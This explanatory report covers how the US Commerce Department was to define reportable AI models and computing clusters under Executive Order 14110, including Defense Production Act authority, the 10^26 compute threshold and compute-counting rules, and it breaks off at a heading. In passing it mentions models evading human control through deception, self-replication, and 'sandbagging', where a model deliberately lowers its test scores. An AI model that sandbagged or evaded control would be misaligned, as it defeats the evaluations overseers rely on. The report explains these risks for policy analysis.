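# How the US Department of Commerce Sets Technical Standards for Reportable AI Models and Computing Clusters

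## What the Secretary of Commerce was asked to define, and who takes part

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. The order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). One action required the Secretary of Commerce to define which AI models and computing clusters (groups of linked machines that can train such models) are large enough that the people responsible for them must report them to the government.

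Commerce surveyed AI companies in January 2024 and proposed a standing reporting rule in September 2024, but had not finalized it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The only definition that ever applied was the order's own temporary thresholds. Since then, the government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements with AI developers and on export controls, which address some of the same concerns.

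### The text of section 4.2

The task sits in section 4.2 of the order, which the Federal Register (2023), the government's official daily journal, printed on 1 November 2023. Subsection 4.2(a) gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a statute that Congress first passed during the Korean War to keep American industry able to support national defence. Any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report on an ongoing basis about:

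- its current and planned training work, and the physical and cyber security around that work;
- who owns and who holds the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs), and how the company guards them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

The red-team results were supposed to be based on testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of Commerce. But NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, so the companies' reports were due six months before the guidance was. Until it was ready, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, influence over real or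 virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

The reporting duty for clusters covered fewer items than the one for models, but it applied to more kinds of owner. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

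Subsection 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define a "set of technical conditions", meaning measurable criteria for deciding which models and computing clusters fall under the reporting duty, and to update them regularly. The Secretary was to do this in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The subsection set no deadline for the first version, but it supplied numerical thresholds to use until then.

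| What the owner or developer has | Stopgap condition for reporting it |
|---|---|
| An AI model | Training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| An AI model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training used more than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations |
| A computing cluster | Machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

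These numbers stand in for something much harder to measure. Section 3 of the order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces, defines a dual-use foundation model as one that:

- learned from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision (it learns from raw data without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
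- performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The examples of such risk are helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model can still meet the definition if it has safeguards.

A company planning a training run cannot test what the finished model will be able to do, but it can estimate how much computation the run will take. However, the computation thresholds match the definition only loosely. The interim conditions covered models trained mostly on DNA or protein sequences, which are hardly "broad data", at a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. The conditions also omit parameters, which are part of the definition.

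Subsection 4.2(c) separately required the Secretary to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary also had to determine the technical conditions for such a model. Until then, a model met the test only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster that met the description in the table. These cloud provisions also had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

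### Operations, speed and clusters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters repeatedly, and each round takes a very large number of multiplications and additions.

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The order defines this as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers use to store numbers that may have a fractional part. An integer operation involves only whole numbers. Because the stopgap conditions count both kinds, a developer could not lower its count by switching its training from one number format to the other.

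FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second, while FLOP counts total operations. The difference is like that between a car's speed and the distance it has travelled. A slow cluster that runs for months can reach the same training compute as a fast one that runs for days. Writers often use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. The order needed both quantities. A total suits a trained model because training it took a fixed number of operations. A cluster is better described by its speed, because its owner can use it for one model this month and something else the next.

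The order describes a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, connected by links fast enough for them to work on a single training job. The machines must be connected "transitively", which means that if machine A connects to B, and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no cable joins them directly. The "theoretical maximum" is the speed the hardware would reach if every chip ran at full speed. Real training runs are slower, but an owner can calculate the maximum from the chips' specifications without monitoring the cluster.

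### Who does what

Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the body that can impose binding requirements on companies. It runs export controls, which decide what technology may leave the country and for whom, and surveys American industries that matter to defence. In its reporting proposal in the Federal Register (2024), BIS traced its survey power to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies. An earlier executive order (13603) delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. BIS cites section 705 of the act and its own regulations, in part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as the source of companies' duty to answer.

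Winston & Strawn (2024), a law firm, pointed out that the existing regulations contain no automatic reporting, so that duty begins only when BIS sends a company a survey. BIS sent surveys on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. A single survey could meet the deadline but could not easily supply information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS then proposed a rule.

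NIST writes measurement methods, benchmarks and guidelines. Section 4.1 of the order directed it to produce guidance on safe development and on red-teaming, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". A company that ignores NIST guidance normally breaks no law. NIST has kept a large role in federal AI policy under both presidents. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in many of its recommended actions.

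The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office inside NIST. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and purpose. Its access to unreleased models depends on the consent of the companies that make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. It adds that the agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not provide for publishing test results. CAISI cannot compel a company to do anything. A 2026 bill would change that by giving it the power to make rules, according to the law firm Haug Partners.

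The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant draft regulations before agencies publish them and collects the views of other agencies. The 2024 reporting proposal counted as significant under Executive Order 12866, which governs this review. OIRA has no direct power over companies, but a rule may get no further than its review. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), from Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS submitted a rule on AI exports to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and that OIRA announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it. BIS had filed it as a final rule, but a US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early draft, according to Tom's Hardware.

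An agency can issue a rule that others wrote. When BIS issued binding controls on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. BIS (2026) gave no reason for the arrangement. The bureau still held the legal power, and companies answer to it for compliance.

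### Five kinds of instrument, from weakest to strongest

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, wrote that companies' voluntary commitments oblige them to share only "whatever information they want to share, whenever they want to share it". If a company breaks its commitment, the government can publicise this or stop cooperating with the company, but it cannot impose a fine.

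Guidance is an agency's published view of good practice. It carries no penalties of its own, but it gives companies and courts a common reference point, and it gains force when a binding instrument refers to it. Section 4.2 moved toward this by linking the red-team reports to tests that NIST would describe.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It binds the officials it names, and it usually affects companies only when those officials act under a statute. Section 4.2 is worded this way: "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" reports. Even the stopgap numbers were instructions to the Secretary, so a company had no duty to report until BIS sent it a survey. The next president can easily revoke an order with a signature.

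A regulation is a rule with the force of law. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them before it can issue one. Bullock notes that it also generally needs a statute that authorises that kind of rule. The agency can then enforce the regulation. For example, violating the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 could have led to civil and criminal penalties.

Regulations also last longer than orders, which can be revoked in a day, as Executive Order 14110 was. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some model weights, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but a year later it was still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS removed most of it only in November 2026, through a new rule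 that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

A statute is an act of Congress. It can bind companies directly or give an agency the power to write rules, and a president cannot revoke it. Congress has never passed a statute that sets a reporting threshold for AI models, so Biden's order had to rely on the Defense Production Act for its authority.

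### What became of the definition

No Secretary of Commerce finalised permanent technical conditions under section 4.2(b). In September 2024, almost eleven months after the order, BIS was still using the stopgap numbers as its starting point and asking the public about changes to them. Its proposal would have added section 702.7 to the survey regulations. The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the instruction to define the conditions. A follow-up order, which CounselStack reproduces, directed agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy. In eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026.

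The main dates run as follows.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the stopgap numbers in section 4.2(b).
- 26 January 2024: BIS sends its mandatory survey to AI developers.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes the proposed reporting rule and takes comments until 11 October.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
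- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- 13 March 2026: OIRA announces that BIS has withdrawn its draft rule on AI exports.
- 12 May 2026: The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concludes that the non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act.
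- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release.
- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.
- December 2026: Section 4.2 remains revoked, and the Secretary's own technical conditions remain unwritten.

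## Finding a law that lets the agency demand reports

### Why an order needs a statute behind it

An executive order binds federal officials because they work for the president, but a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to require something of private companies. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

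Anyone drafting a reporting duty therefore has to find a statute first. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* described Executive Order 14110 as unusual for "placing direct obligations on private actors". The order was intended to do this, but the legal obligation had to come from the Defense Production Act, which the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to use.

The other statutes available to Commerce did not obviously cover an American company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there. The emergency powers behind the order's cloud provisions concern foreign transactions, and export control law mainly concerns technology that goes to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Defense Production Act lets the government require information from "any person", and BIS was already using that power to survey other industries.

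### What section 705 lets the government collect

The act is better known for its other powers, which let the president move government contracts to the front of the queue and pay companies to expand production. The information power is in section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It entitles the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to:

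- obtain information and require reports;
- make people keep records;
- inspect books, records, premises and property;
- take sworn testimony.

The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for enforcing or administering the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence to make clear that this includes information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defence. Most of the later argument about AI reporting is about that sentence.

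Section 705 also restricts when the government can use the power. Someone with the proper authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second restriction could matter for AI, because a company could argue that BIS had no need to demand test results that CAISI was already receiving under its voluntary agreements. That argument would be weak as long as those agreements left out some developers.

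BIS runs these inquiries under its delegated power and part 702 of its regulations. It usually picks an industry and sends its companies a questionnaire that they must answer. A typical recent subject is additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). In November 2026 the Department of War and BIS announced that they would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on it, according to Newsroom America. They wanted to know which problems of qualification, cost and timing were holding the technology back in defence production.

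Under section 705(d), officials may not publish or disclose information a company submits if the president considers it confidential or the company asked for confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer. BIS promised in the Federal Register to treat everything AI developers submitted under its proposed rule as confidential.

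The government can still use the information it keeps confidential. A law-firm note on Mondaq (2023) predicted that the AI reports would help Commerce refine its export controls or add new ones. A company might therefore supply evidence for a later restriction on its own business.

The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to report is a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. That amount is negligible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the threat of prison and the courts' other powers matter more. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 also lets the president ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is violating the act or is about to.

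### The first survey of AI developers

BIS first used this power on AI developers on 26 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey that day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to a news report on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's site, she said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say when the requirement would take effect or what the government might do with the information.

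This description fits a standing rule better than a single survey, because a survey doesn't require a company to report again when it starts another model. Outsiders also had trouble telling what Commerce had done. The White House announced in January that Commerce was already requiring reports on powerful models and large clusters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) didn't conclude until September, after reading the proposed rule, that the announcement had apparently referred to the survey.

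BIS did not name the recipients in its proposal, but it described them as companies that were developing, or planned to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. That description seems to leave out a company that owned a large cluster but trained no such models itself, even though section 4.2 of the order also required cluster owners to report.

BIS wrote that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", which suggests that its questions covered the subjects the order listed.

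Very little is public about the companies' answers. Around the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called the exercise a pilot survey and reported its finding that such information would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards". So BIS thought the answers useful enough to ask for more. Neither account gives any test results or any decision that the answers changed. The confidentiality rules would at least explain the missing results.

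### Whether a production statute covers AI oversight

Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to keep factories supplying the military, and that the act did not authorise continuing supervision of AI. At a House hearing in the 118th Congress, one member complained that the order used "emergency powers" to make developers hand over sensitive proprietary data. "What does this have to do with defense production?" the member asked. The member thought Congress had wisely chosen not to authorise special regulation of AI.

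Part of this complaint was overstated. The member described a duty to notify the government of any new AI system a developer was considering, but the order covered only potential dual-use foundation models. Section 705 also does not require the president to declare a war or an emergency before asking for information. The member's question about defence production was fair, however, because the statute ties the power to the purposes of the act.

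The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, developed the same objection after the 2024 election. It argued that the order stretched the act "beyond its textual and historical purposes", because gathering information and requiring disclosures had little to do with boosting production, stockpiling, or obtaining tangible goods. Its historical argument is stronger than its textual one, because section 705 is about gathering information, and the 2003 sentence allows studies of industrial capability without requiring the government to then buy or stockpile anything.

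Critics also complain more broadly that presidents of both parties have kept enlarging the act. Grabow (2026) calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Grabow's main concern is subsidies for favoured industries, so the criticism applies only indirectly to AI reporting.

Critics could point to the government's own explanations. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) reported that Ben Buchanan, a White House special adviser on AI, told the press in January 2024 that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", which is a consumer-safety purpose. By September the public explanation had moved much closer to the statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting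 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) said the rule was meant to help the department "to assess defense-relevant capabilities".

In its full reply in the Federal Register, BIS argued that section 705 is meant for surveying industries that matter to defence, and that AI had become one. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy. Makers of satellites and radar used them to capture signals and remove noise, and cybersecurity companies used them to detect attacks faster. BIS also cited the act's definition of national defence, which includes homeland security, and the act's statement that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support defence.

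From there BIS gave a reason for each type of information:

- **Who is building models, and who has the hardware to.** The government needs to know whether defence companies will have enough suitable models, or whether it should stimulate their development.
- **How developers train and test models.** An unreliable model inside military equipment could cause accidents and deaths.
- **How developers protect models from attack.** The military cannot depend on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate.
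- **What dangerous capabilities developers have found.** The defence industry has to prepare for adversaries who use such models, for example to develop weapons.

The reasons get weaker as the list goes on. Counting the companies that can build an important product is an ordinary industrial study, and asking whether the product works and is secure is close to one. A test of whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon is harder to describe as a measure of industrial capability. BIS justified it by arguing that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in the defence industrial base to counteract the danger. This reading is possible, but it could cover almost any information about a dangerous technology. The proposal also had a catch-all category, which Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* lists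 as "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

Another disagreement is over whether BIS can demand reports repeatedly. The phrase "industry studies" suggests projects that end, whereas BIS wanted an "ongoing assessment" with regular reports. The text of section 705 supports BIS on this point, because it expressly lets the government require reports and record-keeping and sets no limit on how often. The critics' better argument is that a permanent reporting system aimed at a product's safety starts to look like regulation of that product.

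### How a court might have approached the dispute

Ten weeks before BIS published its proposal, the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to defend their readings of statutes. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, concerned fishing regulations from another part of Commerce. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to decide the best reading for themselves.

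This helped the critics, since BIS could no longer win just by showing that "industry studies" might reasonably include red-team results. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still deliberately give an official discretion by statute, and judges then decide where that discretion ends and whether the official used it reasonably. Section 705 grants discretion in unusually broad terms, with the words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". The government could argue that Congress had let the president choose the questions. Critics could answer that the discretion covers only information for administering the act, and that a judge must decide what falls within that limit.

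The critics could also have relied on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, the Court expects clear authorisation from Congress, and it is especially doubtful when the agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute. Basing federal oversight of frontier AI on a 1950 law, when Congress has set no reporting threshold itself, could look like such a case.

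The government's best answer would have been that it was asking for very little. The reporting duty did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, it applied to a small group of companies, and Congress had expressly authorised industry studies. This answer seems strong for a survey of which companies were training which models, on what machines and with what security, but it is weaker for recurring safety reports, particularly if officials planned to use them to decide whether a model was fit for release.

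No court settled the matter. BIS never finalised the rule, so companies had no final regulation to challenge.

### What the revocation removed

The revocation ended the order's instruction that the Secretary collect the reports and define the technical conditions. It also removed the order's interim thresholds and its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The proposed rule lost its stated basis because BIS had written it to carry out section 4.2.

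Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not remove Commerce's underlying power to demand reports. A president cannot repeal section 705, and Executive Order 13603, which delegates that power to Commerce, is a separate order. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still treated Order 13603 as the source of agencies' delegated powers in August 2026. Part 702 of the regulations also remained in place, as did the confidentiality protections in section 705(d), which do not depend on Order 14110.

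BIS could therefore survey AI developers again without a new executive order. It would have to define the survey's scope and purpose, choose its own threshold for whom to ask, and check that no other agency already had the data. The obstacle is political, since BIS is unlikely to restart the survey on its own initiative while the follow-up order directs it to undo conflicting AI actions.

### Whether section 705 is still in force

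Congress has never made most of the Defense Production Act permanent. It has reauthorised parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that have no expiry date, and Section 705 is not among them.

Most of the Defense Production Act expired on 30 September 2025 while policymakers were still debating its scope, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, this one and one from October 1990 to August 1991. Congress ended the 2025 lapse in November and has since extended the act twice more, each time for less than a year.

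| Law | Date | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records the November extension, and its February 2026 update adds the one from December. The latest date comes from section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap spending law. That law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Trump used the act in October to boost oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In early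 December 2026, section 705 was therefore in force on its old terms and due to expire within days.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would give the expiring provisions a longer renewal, to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would raise the maximum fines for refusing to supply information and for unlawfully disclosing it from $10,000 to $100,000, and would bar the government from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information. It would also limit the separate power over contract priorities to declared emergencies and disasters. The Service's summary includes no such limit on information requests, so the bill would not resolve the complaint that the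 government uses a wartime law for peacetime oversight.

If Congress misses the December date, it is unclear whether BIS could keep collecting information under section 705. The section grants this power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which suggests that BIS could continue. But section 705 is one of the provisions that expire, so a company could argue that the two-year extension expires with it. Under section 706, the government can still prosecute a company for an offence it committed before the lapse.

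## Choosing a measure for models and setting the number

Section 705 lets officials demand reports, but they must first define the scope of the inquiry, so they need a test to determine which developers must respond. Executive Order 14110 based its test on training compute and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It could have used a model's parameter count, training cost, measured capability or number of users, or the developer's revenue.

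Because the reporting duty covers planned training runs, it needs a measure that developers can calculate before training. Different people should also get the same figure for the same model, and higher figures should go with higher risk. No candidate measure fully meets all three requirements.

| Measure | Can a developer know it before training? | Would different people get the same figure? | How closely does it follow risk? |
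|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Mostly, if the rule settles what to count | Loosely, through capability |
| Parameter count | Yes | Yes, though design choices can distort it | Less closely than compute |
| Training cost | Roughly | No, because prices vary between companies and over time | Loosely, through compute |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Yes, under ordinary accounting | Hardly at all |
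| Measured capability | No | Not reliably | Most closely |
| Number of users | No | Often not, especially for openly released models | Well for widespread failures, badly for misuse by a few people |

### The case for compute over the alternatives

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best first test. A leading model can take tens of thousands of chips to train, so its developer has to estimate the compute anyway to plan the budget. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts it without improving its methods gets a weaker model. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

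The last advantage is smaller for a developer that owns its data centres. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that outsiders may be able to repeat a capability test, while checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. In practice, regulators have relied on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the United States nor the European Union had an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

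Parameter count is simpler, but it ignores how much data the model learned from. It is also easy to distort. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process any given piece of text, so a developer can greatly increase the total without a matching gain in capability. A developer can also lower the count after training by pruning parameters that contribute little. Compute already reflects model size, since a larger model needs more operations to process the same data.

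California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, included a cost test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defended the bill as affecting only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. A dollar figure is easy to understand, but a company that rents chips at a discount would record a lower cost than a competitor doing the same training at full price. Chip performance per dollar has also risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. A fixed dollar threshold would therefore exempt training runs about 50 per cent larger each year.

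Revenue is a poor measure of any particular model, but legislators have used it to spare small companies. When the same Assembly committee considered a later bill, SB 53, it added an annual revenue test of $100 million to the compute test to avoid overburdening startups. New York's RAISE Act combines 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Revenue tests can miss a well-funded company that trains a very large model before it earns much. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-size tests for a similar reason, because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential models.

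Measured capability comes closest to what officials worry about, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Testing a finished model is difficult too. Small changes in a question's wording can change the results, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because a better tester might have drawn it out. Heim and Koessler also warn of "sandbagging", where a company or the model itself deliberately lowers the model's score. Executive Order 14409 later adopted a classified capability test, but for a voluntary review of models before release.

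User numbers help identify a different kind of risk, the widespread damage a model's failures can do if millions of people depend on it. The European Union already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to designate very large online platforms. But a developer can't count a model's users until after release, and may never know how many there are if anyone can download the model. Also, a model with very few users could still help one of them build a weapon.

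Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same performance from a quarter of the operations, each operation counts as four. This measure would follow capability more closely, but researchers disagree about which performance test to use for the adjustment. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators leave effective compute for companies to use internally for now.

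### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers in its plan:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces, often parts of words, into which developers divide text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

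Take a planned model with a trillion (10^12) parameters and 16.7 trillion (1.67 × 10^13) training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

This model would sit right at the order's threshold, and slightly more data would make it clearly reportable. Now take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

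Epoch AI's list of large models has the same figure, which is well under half the threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the number of parameters used for each token, not the total. If the trillion-parameter model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to about 10^25 operations.

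The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so utilisation is always below 100 per cent. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, whose peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cluster of 50,000 A100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 3.8 × 10^24 operations a week and pass 10^26 in its 27th week. Someone who ignored utilisation would think the cluster had passed 10^26 in its 11th week.

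The two methods can disagree even when both are applied correctly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. This can add about 2 operations per parameter per token, which raises the real total by up to a third. A count taken from the chips includes these extra operations, but the formula does not. Training a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations by the formula could therefore have taken more than 10^26.

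Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute, though they thought the details mattered little while the largest training runs were growing fourfold each year. Their view is reasonable for sorting models into broad groups, but a company just below a legal threshold would want to know which method the government accepts.

### Deciding which operations count

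The stopgap condition referred to the computing power used to train a model but did not specify where training begins and ends. A permanent definition would have had to settle several questions.

**Fine-tuning.** Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of general data, then fine-tune it on smaller, more specialised data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that the order left it unclear whether, and how far, fine-tuning counted. The European Union's AI Act is clearer, because its recital 111 counts pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before deployment.

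Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14 per cent. They also pointed out that other companies often fine-tune a model after its release, and that each would have to measure the total again if fine-tuning counted.

In **reinforcement learning**, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Developers have used it heavily since late 2024 to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This heavy use undermines the argument that later training is too small to matter. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase such training tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI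 did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It must report the model if the rule counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not if the rule counts only pre-training. The department would also have to specify whether to count the operations used to generate the model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning, which can take much of the compute.

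**Synthetic data and distillation.** A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. In distillation, a related technique, the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's outputs. Both techniques let the smaller model benefit from compute that the developer used on the larger one.

Imagine that the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 10 trillion tokens, and that the developer uses them to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Writing text takes only the 2 operations per parameter needed for prediction. The smaller model's total depends on the rule:

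| What the rule counts | Smaller model's training compute | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and the writing of its data | 2.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Both of these and the larger model's training | 1.26 × 10^26 | Yes |

The broadest rule seems excessive, because a single large model could make dozens of small ones reportable. But the narrowest rule would not cover a small model that had learned most of a large model's dangerous abilities.

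**Discarded runs and experiments.** Companies run many experiments before the final training run and abandon some large runs partway. Epoch AI excludes this work from its figures, which is consistent with the order's reference to the computing used to train "any model". Including experiments would measure the size of a company's research programme more than the scale of any one model. It is harder to decide what to count when a run goes wrong and restarts from an earlier saved version. The operations between that save and the restart did not shape the final model, but the company did perform them while training it.

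**Number precision.** Chips can work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits the move to these shorter formats with an eightfold cut in the power needed for a given amount of training compute. The order counted an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. But anyone applying the hardware method needs the chip's peak speed for the format used in training, or the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

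**Versions of one model.** Developers often release several models built on the same pre-training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that treated every version as a new model would receive many more reports, often with little new information.

### Where 10^26 came from

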